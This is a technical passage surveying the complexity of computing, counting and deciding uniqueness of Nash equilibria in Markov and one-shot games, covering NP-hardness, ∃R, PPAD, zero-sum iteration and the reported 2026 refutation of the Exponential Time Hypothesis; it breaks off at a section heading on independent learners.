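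Bilò and Mavronicolas (2019), in *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games*, prove that these questions stay hard when every payoff is 0 or 1 and the game is symmetric. They also show that deciding whether a game has more than k equilibria is NP-hard for every fixed k, so ruling out an eleventh equilibrium can be hard even after finding ten. Their method combines a small game that has exactly k equilibria with a formula, producing a game that keeps those equilibria and gains more only if the formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether the number of equilibria is odd or even is also hard. Herings and Peeters proved that almost all games have an odd number, but games built from formulas can be exceptions.

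Linear programming can determine whether the equilibrium is unique in two-player zero-sum games with one state, so these results do not apply to them. A player's optimal strategies are the ones that guarantee the value of the game, a condition that can be written as linear constraints. For each action, two linear programs find the lowest and highest probability that an optimal strategy can give it. The equilibrium is unique exactly when these two probabilities are equal for every action of both players.

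### From one-shot games to Markov games

A one-shot game repeated forever is a Markov game with one state. As Hansen and Nie point out, its stationary equilibria correspond to the equilibria of the one-shot game. Deciding whether a Markov game has a single stationary equilibrium is therefore coNP-hard, and counting its stationary equilibria is #P-hard, whatever the discount factor.

Two agents that have learned to play the default have exploitability 0, so no test of individual deviations will find a fault. With γ = 3/4, each agent earns a total of 0, although the game may have a stationary equilibrium that gives each of them 4. Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is as hard as satisfiability.

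Only the stationary equilibria of the repeated game encode the formula. If players may use memory, the formula has at least two variables, and γ is at least 1/2, the game has more than one equilibrium whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The players can use a grim trigger, in which they always choose x and switch to the default forever after any deviation. This is an equilibrium because a player who deviates earns at most 2, and only once, while choosing x earns 1 at every step.

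### When players cannot see the state

Conitzer and Sandholm also study "invisible" Markov games, in which the players never learn the current state, each other's actions or their own payoffs. A deterministic policy is then an infinite sequence of actions fixed in advance. They prove that deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium in deterministic policies is PSPACE-hard, even with two players and deterministic transitions. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time. It contains NP and coNP, and a program with that much memory can also solve every #P problem by checking the candidate certificates one at a time.

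The proof starts from a periodic version of satisfiability. The formula links this period's variables to the next period's, and the problem is to decide whether some infinite sequence of assignments satisfies it in every period. For example, the clauses "x now or x next" and "not x now or not x next" are always satisfied if x alternates between true and false. The n variables in each period have 2ⁿ possible assignments, so a satisfying sequence may have to run for exponentially many periods before it repeats.

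In the game, the players spend each period announcing a true or false value for every variable in turn. At the start of a period, a player can instead challenge a clause that it expects the other player's announcements to violate:

1. The challenger earns 1 immediately if the other player's first value does not satisfy the clause, and loses 1 if it does.
2. The other player does not know about the challenge and continues with its planned sequence. The game compares the rest of this period's values and all of the next period's with the clause. Each value that satisfies the clause costs the challenger 4, which is worth more than 2 after discounting.
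3. The game then enters a permanent final state, where the players repeat a game like rock-paper-scissors for tiny payoffs.

The final game has no equilibrium in deterministic policies, so no deterministic equilibrium of the whole game can include a challenge. If the players announce a sequence that satisfies every copy of the formula, any challenge lowers the challenger's payoff, so the announcements are an equilibrium. If no such sequence exists, then whatever the players announce, some player gains by challenging. The game therefore has a deterministic equilibrium exactly when some sequence satisfies every copy of the periodic formula.

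When players can see the state, a deterministic stationary profile has a short description, and we can check whether it is an equilibrium by solving linear programs. Deciding whether a game has such an equilibrium is therefore in NP.

### Three or more players and the real numbers

In a two-player one-shot game, once we know which actions each player uses, the equilibrium conditions are linear in the probabilities. If a second equilibrium exists, then one exists whose probabilities are short fractions, and it can serve as a certificate of non-uniqueness. With three players, each player's payoff depends on products of the other two players' probabilities, so the conditions become polynomial equations whose solutions may be irrational. Solutions can also be irrational with two players if the game has several states, because the probabilities then multiply the values of later states. This happens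 in Raghavan's two-player zero-sum example, where √13 appears. Hansen and Nie construct three-player turn-based discounted games whose only stationary equilibrium has irrational probabilities.

Complexity theorists use the class ∃R (read "exists R") for such problems. The standard problem in this class is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. *Beyond Bits* (2026) describes ∃R as an analogue of NP in which certificates may be real numbers and the checker does exact arithmetic. Some certificates can't be written out in digits, such as a solution to x² = 2, and others are too long to write out in practice. If the first variable is 2 and each later variable is the square of the one before, the value after 30 squarings has more than a billion binary digits.

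A Markov game has more than one stationary equilibrium exactly when there are two lists of probabilities and values that both satisfy the equations for the values, use only actions with the highest value in each state, and differ in at least one probability. These conditions are all polynomial equations and inequalities, so deciding whether a game has more than one stationary equilibrium is in ∃R for any number of players.

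Deciding whether some equilibrium gives each player at least a stated payoff can be ∃ℝ-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ. In *∃ℝ-Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, Hansen and Sølvsten (2020) prove this for stationary equilibria of turn-based games with seven players, and credit Garg and colleagues with proving it for one-shot games with three or more players. The turn-based result holds even if the game can never return to a state it has left, although backward induction quickly finds *some* equilibrium of such a game.

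The proof uses the players' choices to do arithmetic. Player 1 stores a number xᵢ between 0 and 1 as the probability of one of its two choices in a state vᵢ. That choice gives 1 to players 2 and 4, and the other gives 1 to players 3 and 5. To multiply xᵢ by xⱼ, the game moves to a state where player 1 should use the probability xᵢ again, but first players 2 and 3 each get a chance to leave for vᵢ. Player 3 does better by leaving if player 1 is about to use a probability above xᵢ, and player 2 does if the probability is below xᵢ. Players 4 and 5 can then leave in the same way if a choice that should have probability xⱼ is about to have a different one. If nobody leaves, play reaches a particular outcome with probability xᵢxⱼ.

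Random moves combine these products so that player 6's payoff rises with the value of a polynomial and player 7's falls. Either player can leave for a fixed payoff, and both are willing to stay only if the polynomial equals 0. Player 1 gets its highest payoff only if nobody leaves. So a stationary equilibrium that gives player 1 this payoff, and players 2 and 3 suitable payoffs, exists exactly when the polynomial equations have a solution.

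These games have no discounting and give payoffs only when they end, but the result also holds for discounted games. Since no state recurs, we can add dummy moves until every route to the end has the same length. Discounting then multiplies every payoff by the same factor.

The question is even harder when policies can use memory. Hansen and Sølvsten report that Ummels and Wojtczak proved the payoff question undecidable for undiscounted turn-based games with ten players and history-dependent policies, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every such game. Das and colleagues later proved the same result for five players.

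### The counting hierarchy

Until 2026, the best general upper bound on ∃R was PSPACE. *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (June 2026) still listed as open whether ∃R lies in a smaller class, the counting hierarchy. The hierarchy's first level contains problems of deciding whether more than half of all possible guesses pass a quick check. At each higher level, the check may also use answers to problems from the level below.

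OpenAI proved the containment in October 2026 with an internal model, a result listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* as "Existential–universal real sentences in the counting hierarchy". *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) gives a similar proof, written almost entirely by ChatGPT, that lowers the level in the hierarchy from 26 to 4. The proof turns the polynomial system into a question about the critical points of one polynomial, which may have exponentially many. The non-real critical points come in conjugate pairs, and each pair contributes a positive factor to a certain product. The sign of the product therefore shows whether an odd number of real points pass a test. If any of the points solve the system, random hashing makes it likely that some test is passed by exactly one of them.

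Meiburg shows that a fast program that can query the fourth level can count the real solutions of such a system, or recognise that there are infinitely many. Each stationary equilibrium is one solution of the equilibrium conditions, so the same program can count the stationary equilibria of any finite discounted Markov game with rational data. The containment also covers questions that alternate between "there is" and "for all" a fixed number of times, such as "Is there a stationary equilibrium that every player likes at least as much as every other stationary equilibrium?" This question alternates once, so Meiburg's general bound puts it at level 35.

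The new results tie these problems more closely together, but they don't make any of them easier to solve in practice, and the hardness results still hold. If satisfying assignments could be counted quickly, the first level of the hierarchy would contain only easy problems, and so would every level above it. A fast method for counting the equilibria of two-player one-shot games would therefore also give fast methods for deciding uniqueness and meeting payoff demands in Markov games with any number of players. A PSPACE bound was too weak to show this.

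### Approximate equilibria

For any ε above 0, profiles close enough to an equilibrium are also ε-Nash equilibria, so any game where some player has a choice has infinitely many of them. It still makes sense to ask whether a game has an equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges. *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (Asadi, Brice and colleagues, 2025) studies this question for turn-based games that give payoffs when they end. If such a game has a stationary equilibrium with payoffs in the given ranges, the paper's method finds a stationary ε-Nash equilibrium with payoffs within ε of those ranges.

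One obstacle is that an exact equilibrium may need extremely small probabilities. Asadi and colleagues construct a five-player game in which meeting the payoff demand forces a chain of probabilities, each the square of the one before: 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. After ten squarings, the probability is 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, which has 308 zeros after the decimal point. They prove that if a suitable equilibrium exists, then one exists whose probabilities are at worst doubly exponentially small in the size of the game, as in this example. Such numbers are short in floating-point form, which stores a few leading digits and an exponent, and rounding to this form changes the payoffs only slightly.

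The method guesses a rounded profile and then checks it by solving one MDP per player. Linear programming is no longer fast here, because it would need the tiny probabilities written out in full. Asadi and colleagues instead use one query per player to a solver for NP problems. This places the search in the class FNP^NP, which is above NP but inside the counting hierarchy.

They also prove that the approximate question is NP-hard, even for two players. In their proof, ε shrinks exponentially as the formula grows and is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ for a formula with ten variables and 40 clauses. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a fast method for a fixed tolerance such as 0.01. In the five-player game, an approximate equilibrium can have 0 in place of the smallest probabilities. Asadi and colleagues conjecture that approximate equilibria never need doubly exponentially small probabilities. If so, the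 approximate question would be in NP.

### Worst cases and small games

NP-hardness means that no method is fast on every game unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. Many individual games are still easy to check. A condition such as strong monotonicity proves uniqueness without any search, and finding a second equilibrium disproves it. The hard cases are those where no such condition holds and no second equilibrium turns up.

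For small games, we can check every case. A two-player one-shot game with k actions per player has (2ᵏ − 1)² ways to choose which actions each player uses, and we can use linear programming to check each one for equilibria. The game built from "x or y" has eight actions per player, so it has 65,025 cases, which a computer can check quickly. The game with 701 actions per player has about 10⁴²² cases, too many to check.

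Each added state in which the players have a choice multiplies the number of cases to check. In the two-state game, each player has two actions in one state and can play either action alone or mix the two, so there are nine cases. Only one of them contains an equilibrium, as calculated in the first section. In the ten-state matching game, both players have two actions in every state, which gives 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion cases. Equilibria can be much easier to enumerate in games with more structure, such as the investment game of Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, which never returns to an earlier stage.

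## How hard is it to compute one equilibrium?

Every finite discounted Markov game has a stationary equilibrium, but computing one is hard in general-sum games, even when there are only two players, they take turns, and the equilibrium need only be approximate. Computing one is much easier in two-player zero-sum games, though the amount of computation grows as the discount factor approaches 1.

### Why NP-hardness does not fit

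Finding one equilibrium almost certainly can't be proved hard by a reduction from satisfiability, the method used for deciding uniqueness and counting equilibria. Such a reduction would give a fast way to turn any formula into a game, and a fast way to tell from any approximate equilibrium of that game whether the formula is satisfiable. Even an unsatisfiable formula's game has an approximate equilibrium, which anyone can check with one linear program per player. That equilibrium would be a short certificate that no assignment satisfies the formula. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have such a certificate, so NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists believe. For this reason, Deng and colleagues concluded in 2021 that finding approximate stationary equilibria is very unlikely to be NP-hard.

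In Conitzer and Sandholm's formula games, both players choosing the default is an equilibrium whatever the formula is, so finding that equilibrium gives no information about the formula.

### The end of a path

In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution because a finite path has two ends. Its standard problem, End of the Line, uses two small programs to describe a huge graph whose vertices are all strings of n bits. The successor program S and the predecessor program P each turn one string into another, and the graph has an arrow from u to v exactly when S(u) = v and P(v) = u. Each vertex has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated vertices. The all-zeros string has an arrow out and none in, so it is one end of a path. The task is to find any other vertex with exactly one arrow, such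 as the other end of that path.

Checking an answer takes a few runs of S and P. Finding one may take far longer, because with n = 100 a path can have about 10³⁰ vertices, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead along it. PPAD contains every search problem that we can translate quickly into this one. In this problem, any end will do. Finding the end of the particular path that starts at all zeros is probably much harder, since it is PSPACE-complete according to Deng and colleagues.

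The two-state game shows what paths have to do with equilibria. Recall that player 1 sends with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Draw all pairs (p, q) as a square, lay a grid with spacing 0.01 over it, and cut each small square along the diagonal from lower left to upper right. Farina's map raises the probability of an action that does better than average. We colour each grid point by what the map does there:

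- red if p goes up;
- blue if p does not go up but q does;
- green if neither goes up.

Player 1 gains by sending more often when q is below 5/12, and player 2 gains by sending more often when p is above 2/3. Points below the line q = 5/12 are therefore red, except on the right-hand edge, where p is already 1 and the points are blue. Above the line, points are green left of p = 2/3 and blue right of it, except on the top edge, where q can't rise and all points are green.

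A triangle with corners of all three colours lies close to a fixed point, because p rises at only one corner, and q rises at another corner but not at the green one. To find such a triangle, we call every side that joins a red corner to a green one a door. A triangle with all three colours has one door, a triangle with only red and green corners has two, and every other triangle has none. The outside of the big square has a single door, on the left edge between q = 0.41 and q = 0.42. We enter there and leave each two-door triangle by its other door. The walk passes through two triangles in each of 66 small squares, and the 133rd triangle has corners (0.66, 0.41), (0.66, 0.42) and (0.67, 0.42), coloured red, green and blue. The exact equilibrium, p = 2/3 and q = 5/12, lies on one of its sides.

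Each triangle on the walk has a definite next and previous triangle, which S and P compute. Similar colourings work with more probabilities, but the grid becomes enormous. If two players each choose between two actions in each of 20 states, there are 40 probabilities and about 10⁸⁰ grid points.

Deng and colleagues use an End of the Line problem of this kind to prove that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium of a Markov game is in PPAD. They bound how sharply a map like Farina's can change. If no probability moves by more than d, no output moves by more than 9nS²A²R/(1−γ)² times d, where n is the number of players, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions and R the largest reward. The factor is 13,824 for the two-state game. Because the factor is not extremely large, each grid point has a short address even when the required accuracy is high, and the programs S and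 P stay small.

The problem is also PPAD-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. This follows from earlier results on one-shot games, which are Markov games with one state and γ = 0. Finding approximate stationary equilibria is therefore PPAD-complete, meaning that it is both in PPAD and PPAD-hard. By this measure, adding states makes the problem no harder, even though it multiplies the number of deterministic policies.

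### Players as logic gates

The hardness above applies when the tolerance ε may shrink as the game grows. In 2022 Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, and separately Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, proved that the problem stays PPAD-hard for some fixed ε, even in turn-based games with γ = 1/2. The proof by Jin and colleagues uses more players as the games grow, while the one by Daskalakis and colleagues uses only two. Neither paper gives a value for ε, but Hansen and Nie proved that the problem is PPAD-hard for every ε below (3 − 2√2)/288, about 0.0006, when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and values are normalised.

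These proofs build a game whose players behave like the gates of a circuit. The two-state game already contains two such gates. A player's probability of sending counts as *true* if it is near 1, *false* if it is near 0, and *undefined* in between. Player 2 wants to send when p is above 2/3 and keep when it is below, so player 2 copies player 1. Player 1 wants to send when q is below 5/12 and keep when it is above, so player 1 negates player 2. In equilibrium, each player's value must therefore equal its own negation. Neither true nor false satisfies this, so both values are undefined in the mixed equilibrium.

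Hansen and Nie start from a problem called Pure-Circuit, whose circuits may contain such loops. The task is to label each node true, false or undefined so that every gate is satisfied. To rule out labelling every node undefined, the circuits include a gate called PURIFY, which has two outputs. Both must copy the input if it is true or false, and at least one must be true or false even if the input is undefined. Thresholds can implement this gate. Suppose one output is true when a probability is above 0.3, and the other when it is above 0.7. At 0.5 the first is true and the second false. No probability is close to both thresholds, so at least one output is always clearly true or false. The nodes also split into two groups, with every gate connecting one group to the other, so the game needs only two players, each controlling one group.

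In an ε-Nash equilibrium, a player may choose the worse action some of the time if it loses no more than ε. If ε is too large, the gates can give wrong outputs and the equilibrium no longer solves the circuit. Hansen and Nie's theorem therefore does not rule out a fast method for ε = 0.01, which is about 17 times their limit. On the same scale, the profile p = 0.6, q = 0.4 in the two-state game has an ε of about 0.013.

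### Correlation helps only if policies can keep time

In a one-shot game, a coarse correlated equilibrium is easy to find because its conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions. If two players have ten actions each, the linear program has 100 unknowns and 20 main constraints, one for each action that a player could commit to in advance. Nash equilibria are hard to find because the players must randomize independently, so the conditions contain products of their separate probabilities. Allowing correlation removes these products.

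A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of a Markov game assigns one joint distribution to each state, and the players' actions are drawn from it at every visit. The payoffs in each state include the discounted values of later states, which depend on the distributions there. The equilibrium conditions therefore multiply unknowns from different states, much as the Nash conditions multiply unknowns from different players.

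In a turn-based game, only one player has a choice in each state, so a joint distribution over actions is just that player's mixture. Every stationary CCE is therefore a stationary Nash equilibrium, and Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang's hardness result for two-player turn-based games also covers stationary CCE. The result applies to any method whose final policies depend only on the current state, including independent learning.

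Suppose instead that policies may also depend on the number of steps played so far. We can then cut the game off after H steps and work backwards from the end, solving one linear program at each state and step to find a CCE. After step H the players can do anything, because the remaining rewards are worth little. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 66 is worth less than 0.01 in total, so a game with ten states needs 660 linear programs.

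Turn-based games don't need linear programs, because at each step the player who moves picks its best action. In the two-state game with γ = 3/4, rewards after the 25th step are worth at most 0.009, so 25 steps of backward induction give a deterministic 0.01-Nash equilibrium, measured from the start of play. Its actions follow the same cycle that keeps backward induction from settling on a stationary policy. Because the players can choose actions based on the time step, they can follow this cycle and don't have to find the exact mixture that balances it.

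Letting strategies depend on the time step helps less for Nash equilibria of games with simultaneous moves. Each step of backward induction requires a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, and finding one is PPAD-complete with two players.

### Equilibria that no computer can write down

Raghavan's example, whose solution involves √13, has simultaneous moves. Hansen and Nie prove that two-player turn-based games, by contrast, have a stationary equilibrium with rational probabilities whenever all the numbers that define the game are rational, and that finding an exact one is in PPAD.

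In a state where player 2 moves, player 2 uses only its best actions in equilibrium, but may mix them in any proportions. Player 1's value in that state can therefore be any number between the lowest and the highest that those actions give player 1. We can write the equilibrium conditions in terms of the values alone, and once we know which actions are best, all of these conditions are linear. Linear conditions with rational coefficients have rational solutions. We then recover the probabilities from the values by division. We solved the two-state game in this order in the first section.

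With a third player this no longer works. A single mixture by player 3 has to produce the right values for players 1 and 2 at once, so the probabilities stay in the equations, multiplied by unknown values. This is why the three-player games of the previous section have only an irrational stationary equilibrium. With four players, Hansen and Nie prove that finding an exact stationary equilibrium is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. Such sums can be extremely close to that number, and nobody had proved a good limit on how many digits a program needs for the comparison.

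Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis distinguished these cases by the arithmetic a circuit may do. PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a fixed point of a circuit that may add, subtract, take maxima and minima, and multiply by constants. If the circuit may also multiply or divide one variable by another, its fixed points can be irrational, and the class is FIXP. Finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete even in one-shot games with three or more players.

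A computer that outputs finitely many digits can only approximate an irrational equilibrium. A strategy profile can be approximate in the sense that no player can gain much by deviating, which makes it an ε-Nash equilibrium, or in the sense that its probabilities are close to those of an exact equilibrium. Only the first is easy to test. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) includes an example of a profile that satisfies the first condition but fails the second completely. In a simple game of this sort, each player receives a tiny reward δ for choosing A and nothing for choosing B, whatever the others do. Everyone choosing A is the only equilibrium. If everyone chooses B, nobody can gain more than δ by switching, yet every probability is as far from its equilibrium value as it can be.

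The difference can matter to other players. If player 2 also receives 10 whenever player 1 chooses B, then player 2 receives 10 per step under the profile with tiny gains, compared with about 0 at the equilibrium.

Making the tolerance much smaller than any reward in the game avoids this in the example, but not in general. A game with three or more players can create tiny differences by repeated squaring, like the chain of probabilities in the previous section's five-player game. A profile can therefore pass any practical test of exploitability and still be far from every exact equilibrium.

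### Zero-sum games

Two-player zero-sum games avoid most of these difficulties because Shapley's iteration converges to the one correct list of values. Each round requires solving one small linear program per state. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1−γ), so if we start from 0 in every state, the error after k rounds is at most γᵏ/(1−γ).

If every value is within e of the truth, the policies computed from them can still lose up to 2γe/(1−γ) against a best response, because small mistakes can recur at every step. The table gives the number of rounds that guarantee accuracy to within 1% of the largest possible total.

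| Discount factor γ | Rounds until values are within 1% | Rounds until each policy loses at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 72 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 985 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 12,199 |

A game with 20 states and γ = 0.999 thus needs about 244,000 small linear programs, which a computer can solve easily. For any fixed γ the method is fast. But the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), and a γ very close to 1 takes only a few digits to write. With γ = 1 − 2⁻³⁰, the number in the first column would be about five billion.

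Such discount factors arise naturally. In a mean-payoff game, two players take turns moving along the arrows of a graph, each arrow carries a whole-number reward, and player 1 wants a high long-run average. Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson showed in 1996 that solving the discounted version gives the exact answer if γ is at least 1 − 1/(4n³W), where n is the number of states and W the largest reward. With 100 states and rewards up to 1,000, this bound is within one four-billionth of 1. Parity games, which engineers use to verify software, can push the bound much closer to 1. Each state has a whole number, and player 1 wins if the largest number that keeps recurring is even. Converting a parity game to a mean-payoff game requires rewards that grow exponentially with those numbers.

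In turn-based zero-sum games, both players have deterministic optimal policies, which can certify either a *yes* or a *no* answer to a question about the game's value. Such questions are therefore in both NP and coNP, but for decades nobody found a polynomial-time method. *OpenAI Math Collection*, released on the night of 6 October 2026 (Fortnow, *Open No More*, 2026), lists OpenAI's quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games under a single heading. In this grouping, "stochastic games" usually means turn-based games with random moves.

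Quasipolynomial time grows a little faster than polynomial time. An example is n to the power log₂ n, which for n = 1,000 is about 10³⁰ steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. A quasipolynomial algorithm for parity games had existed since 2017. In turn-based zero-sum games, the newer algorithms close most of the gap in running time between fixed γ and γ close to 1. They don't work for general-sum games, where Hansen and Nie's hardness result applies even when two players take turns.

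Zero-sum games with simultaneous moves are less well understood when γ is part of the input. Hansen and Nie report that computing an exact solution is as hard as the square-root sum problem. The problem of approximating the values is in UEOPL, a small class inside PPAD where the path has only one possible end and a computable quantity rises along it.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

PPAD-hardness doesn't establish how long a program needs if it can't finish in polynomial time. Some theorems about approximate equilibria do, but they depend on assumptions about satisfiability or End of the Line. One of these assumptions was shown to be false in October 2026.

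The theorems concern two-player one-shot games with N actions per player and a fixed ε. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that such a game always has an ε-Nash equilibrium in which each player picks uniformly from a short list of actions, with repeats allowed. A list of about 12 ln N/ε² actions drawn at random from an exact equilibrium is enough, because averages over that many draws are close to the true expected payoffs. Trying every pair of lists takes time N^(c log N) for some constant c, which is quasipolynomial. At N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 each list has about 8,300 entries, so the method is useful only in theory. In a Markov game each state needs its own lists, so every added state multiplies the number of combinations to try. This is why finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player Markov game can be PPAD-hard even for a fixed ε, without an assumption about running times.

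In 2015 Braverman, Ko and Weinstein proved a nearly matching lower bound for a harder task, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best possible. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that no program solves every 3-SAT formula (satisfiability with at most three literals per clause) with n variables in time 2^(cn).

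The proof turns a formula of size M into a game with N actions per player, where N is about 2^√M, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Each player names values for about √M variables or clauses at once, and the players get lower payoffs when they disagree. Two random sets of √M items out of M usually overlap, as in the birthday paradox. For example, two sets of 100 out of 10,000 share an item about 63% of the time. Since log N is about √M, 2ᴹ is about N^(log N), so the lower bound for 3-SAT becomes a quasipolynomial lower bound for computing equilibria.

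OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on 26 October 2026 that ETH is false. A day later, Anthropic published its own proof, formalised in Lean, in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October. Both companies' algorithms also count satisfying assignments. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since published an 18-page elementary proof.

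Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The factor log log n/√log n tends to 0, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0, but the factor shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and no hidden constant, it is 0.97 for a million variables and 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶ variables. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) mentions a method from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.69n). Under the same assumptions, the new bound would beat that only beyond about 2⁸⁶ variables.

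The actual thresholds are much higher. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. For algorithms of the type Anthropic used, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no choice of parameters would bring a gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The refutation removes a premise from theorems that assume ETH, but it does not make any equilibrium easier to compute in practice.

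### What remains of the lower bounds

Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. It implies that no program solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c < 1. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because n log log n/√log n is larger than n^c for all large enough n.

Brunner and colleagues prove a general rule for transferring lower bounds through reductions. Suppose a reduction turns a formula of size s into an instance of a problem, and some parameter k of the instance, such as its size, is at most about sᵇ. Then, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no program solves the problem in time 2^(k^(1/b − ξ)) times a polynomial in the instance's length, for any fixed ξ > 0. The rule covers reductions that take subexponential time, such as the one in Braverman, Ko and Weinstein's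 proof.

We can apply the rule with k = log N. Since log N is about √M, b is 1/2, and the rule excludes time 2^((log N)^(2−ξ)), which equals N^((log N)^(1−ξ)). The original bound was N^(log N), up to smaller factors in the exponent. At N = 2²⁰, about a million actions, the exponent of N falls from 20 to about 15 if ξ = 0.1. The most important conclusion, that no polynomial-time method finds a good approximate equilibrium, still holds, because such a method would solve 3-SAT in time of about 2^√M. For a million variables, that exponent is about 1,000 before logarithmic factors, while the exponent in the new algorithm's formula is 970,000.

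Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, removed the requirement of a good total payoff. Under an assumption called "ETH for PPAD", there is some fixed ε for which finding *any* ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game takes time N^((log N)^(1−o(1))), where o(1) tends to 0 as N grows. The assumption is that End of the Line takes time 2^(M/polylog M) when the programs S and P have total length M, where polylog M is some fixed power of log M. The Satisfiability Hypothesis can't support this theorem, because nobody knows how to translate satisfiability into a PPAD problem, and a translation would make NP equal coNP.

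The new 3-SAT algorithms apply to End of the Line because its solutions are quick to check. A string v is a solution if S(P(v)) differs from v and v is not the start, or if P(S(v)) differs from v. The formula for this condition has one variable for each bit of v and one for the output of each logic gate in S and P. A few clauses per gate force the gate's variable to equal its output. For a gate that computes z = "x or y", they are "not x or z", "not y or z" and "x or y or not z". A few more clauses require the final output to differ from v somewhere. The number of variables is proportional to the number of gates G, so we can find a solution in time 2^O(G log log G/√log G) by fixing the bits of v one at a time.

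The gain depends on the size of the formula. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that for some graph problems the natural formula has about n log n variables. The extra log n outweighs the saving, so the new algorithms bring no gain there. They do bring a gain for End of the Line, because its formula has no such extra factor. A strict version of the assumption, in which End of the Line takes time 2^(cG) for some fixed c > 0, is therefore false.

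Rubinstein's theorem still holds as stated because the o(1) in its bound already allows the exponent to shrink by powers of log M, and the new algorithms shrink it by less than one factor of log M. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in time 2^(n^0.99) would refute both assumptions.

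When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every profile is a 1-Nash equilibrium. Assuming ETH for PPAD, Deng, Li and colleagues extend the bound to every fixed ε below 1, proving that for each such ε there is a fixed number of players for which finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes at least quasipolynomial time. Under this assumption, polynomial-time methods therefore cannot guarantee the same ε below 1 for every number of players. Good guarantees are still possible with few players, as polynomial-time methods reach an ε of about 0.31 for two players and about 0.5 for three. With normalised values, these results carry over to one-state Markov games.

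### The PCP theorem for PPAD

The birthday argument works only if errors are common. If a wrong assignment broke only one clause among thousands, two random sets would almost never reveal the error. For satisfiability, the PCP theorem of the 1990s solves this problem by converting a formula into one where either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment breaks at least a fixed share of them. In 2016 Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured a counterpart for PPAD.

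*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states the conjecture formally. A generalised circuit has nodes with values between 0 and 1 and gates that add, subtract, copy, scale or compare them, and it may contain loops. The conjecture is that it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a small fixed share of the gates to within a fixed tolerance. *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof, titled "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD".

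The theorem makes several conditional results unconditional. One, described by Deng, Li and colleagues, concerns games in which each player has two actions and plays against at most three others. In these games, it is PPAD-hard to find a profile in which all but a small share of the players can gain at most ε. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that the conjecture is equivalent to the hardness of Pure-Circuit with some gates allowed to fail. Hansen and Nie translate Pure-Circuit into two-player Markov games. Their theorem requires small gains from every state, whereas the average over starting states can be small even if the gains from a few states are large. Proving hardness for the average would require game gadgets that still work when some gates fail, and the PCP theorem provides the circuits to build them from.

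"Quasilinear" means that an End of the Line problem of size M becomes a circuit of size M times a power of log M. Under ETH for PPAD, solving a circuit with G gates therefore takes time at least 2^(G/polylog G). If the circuit had size M², the lower bound would be only about 2^√G. Combining the quasilinear version with the birthday argument gives another way to derive Rubinstein's quasipolynomial lower bound. If a further reduction turned each gate into a fixed number of states, it would give a lower bound of 2^(S/polylog S) for Markov games with S states and fixed ε. All of these running times depend on ETH for PPAD, because the PCP theorem does not prove that End of the Line takes exponential time.

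## Why can independent learners fail to settle, however long they train?

Independent learners can go on adjusting to each other forever. Each agent updates its policy from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment, which keeps changing as they learn. Extra training time does not remove this obstacle, which is separate from the limits that PPAD-hardness places on what a program can compute in a reasonable time.

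### A moving target

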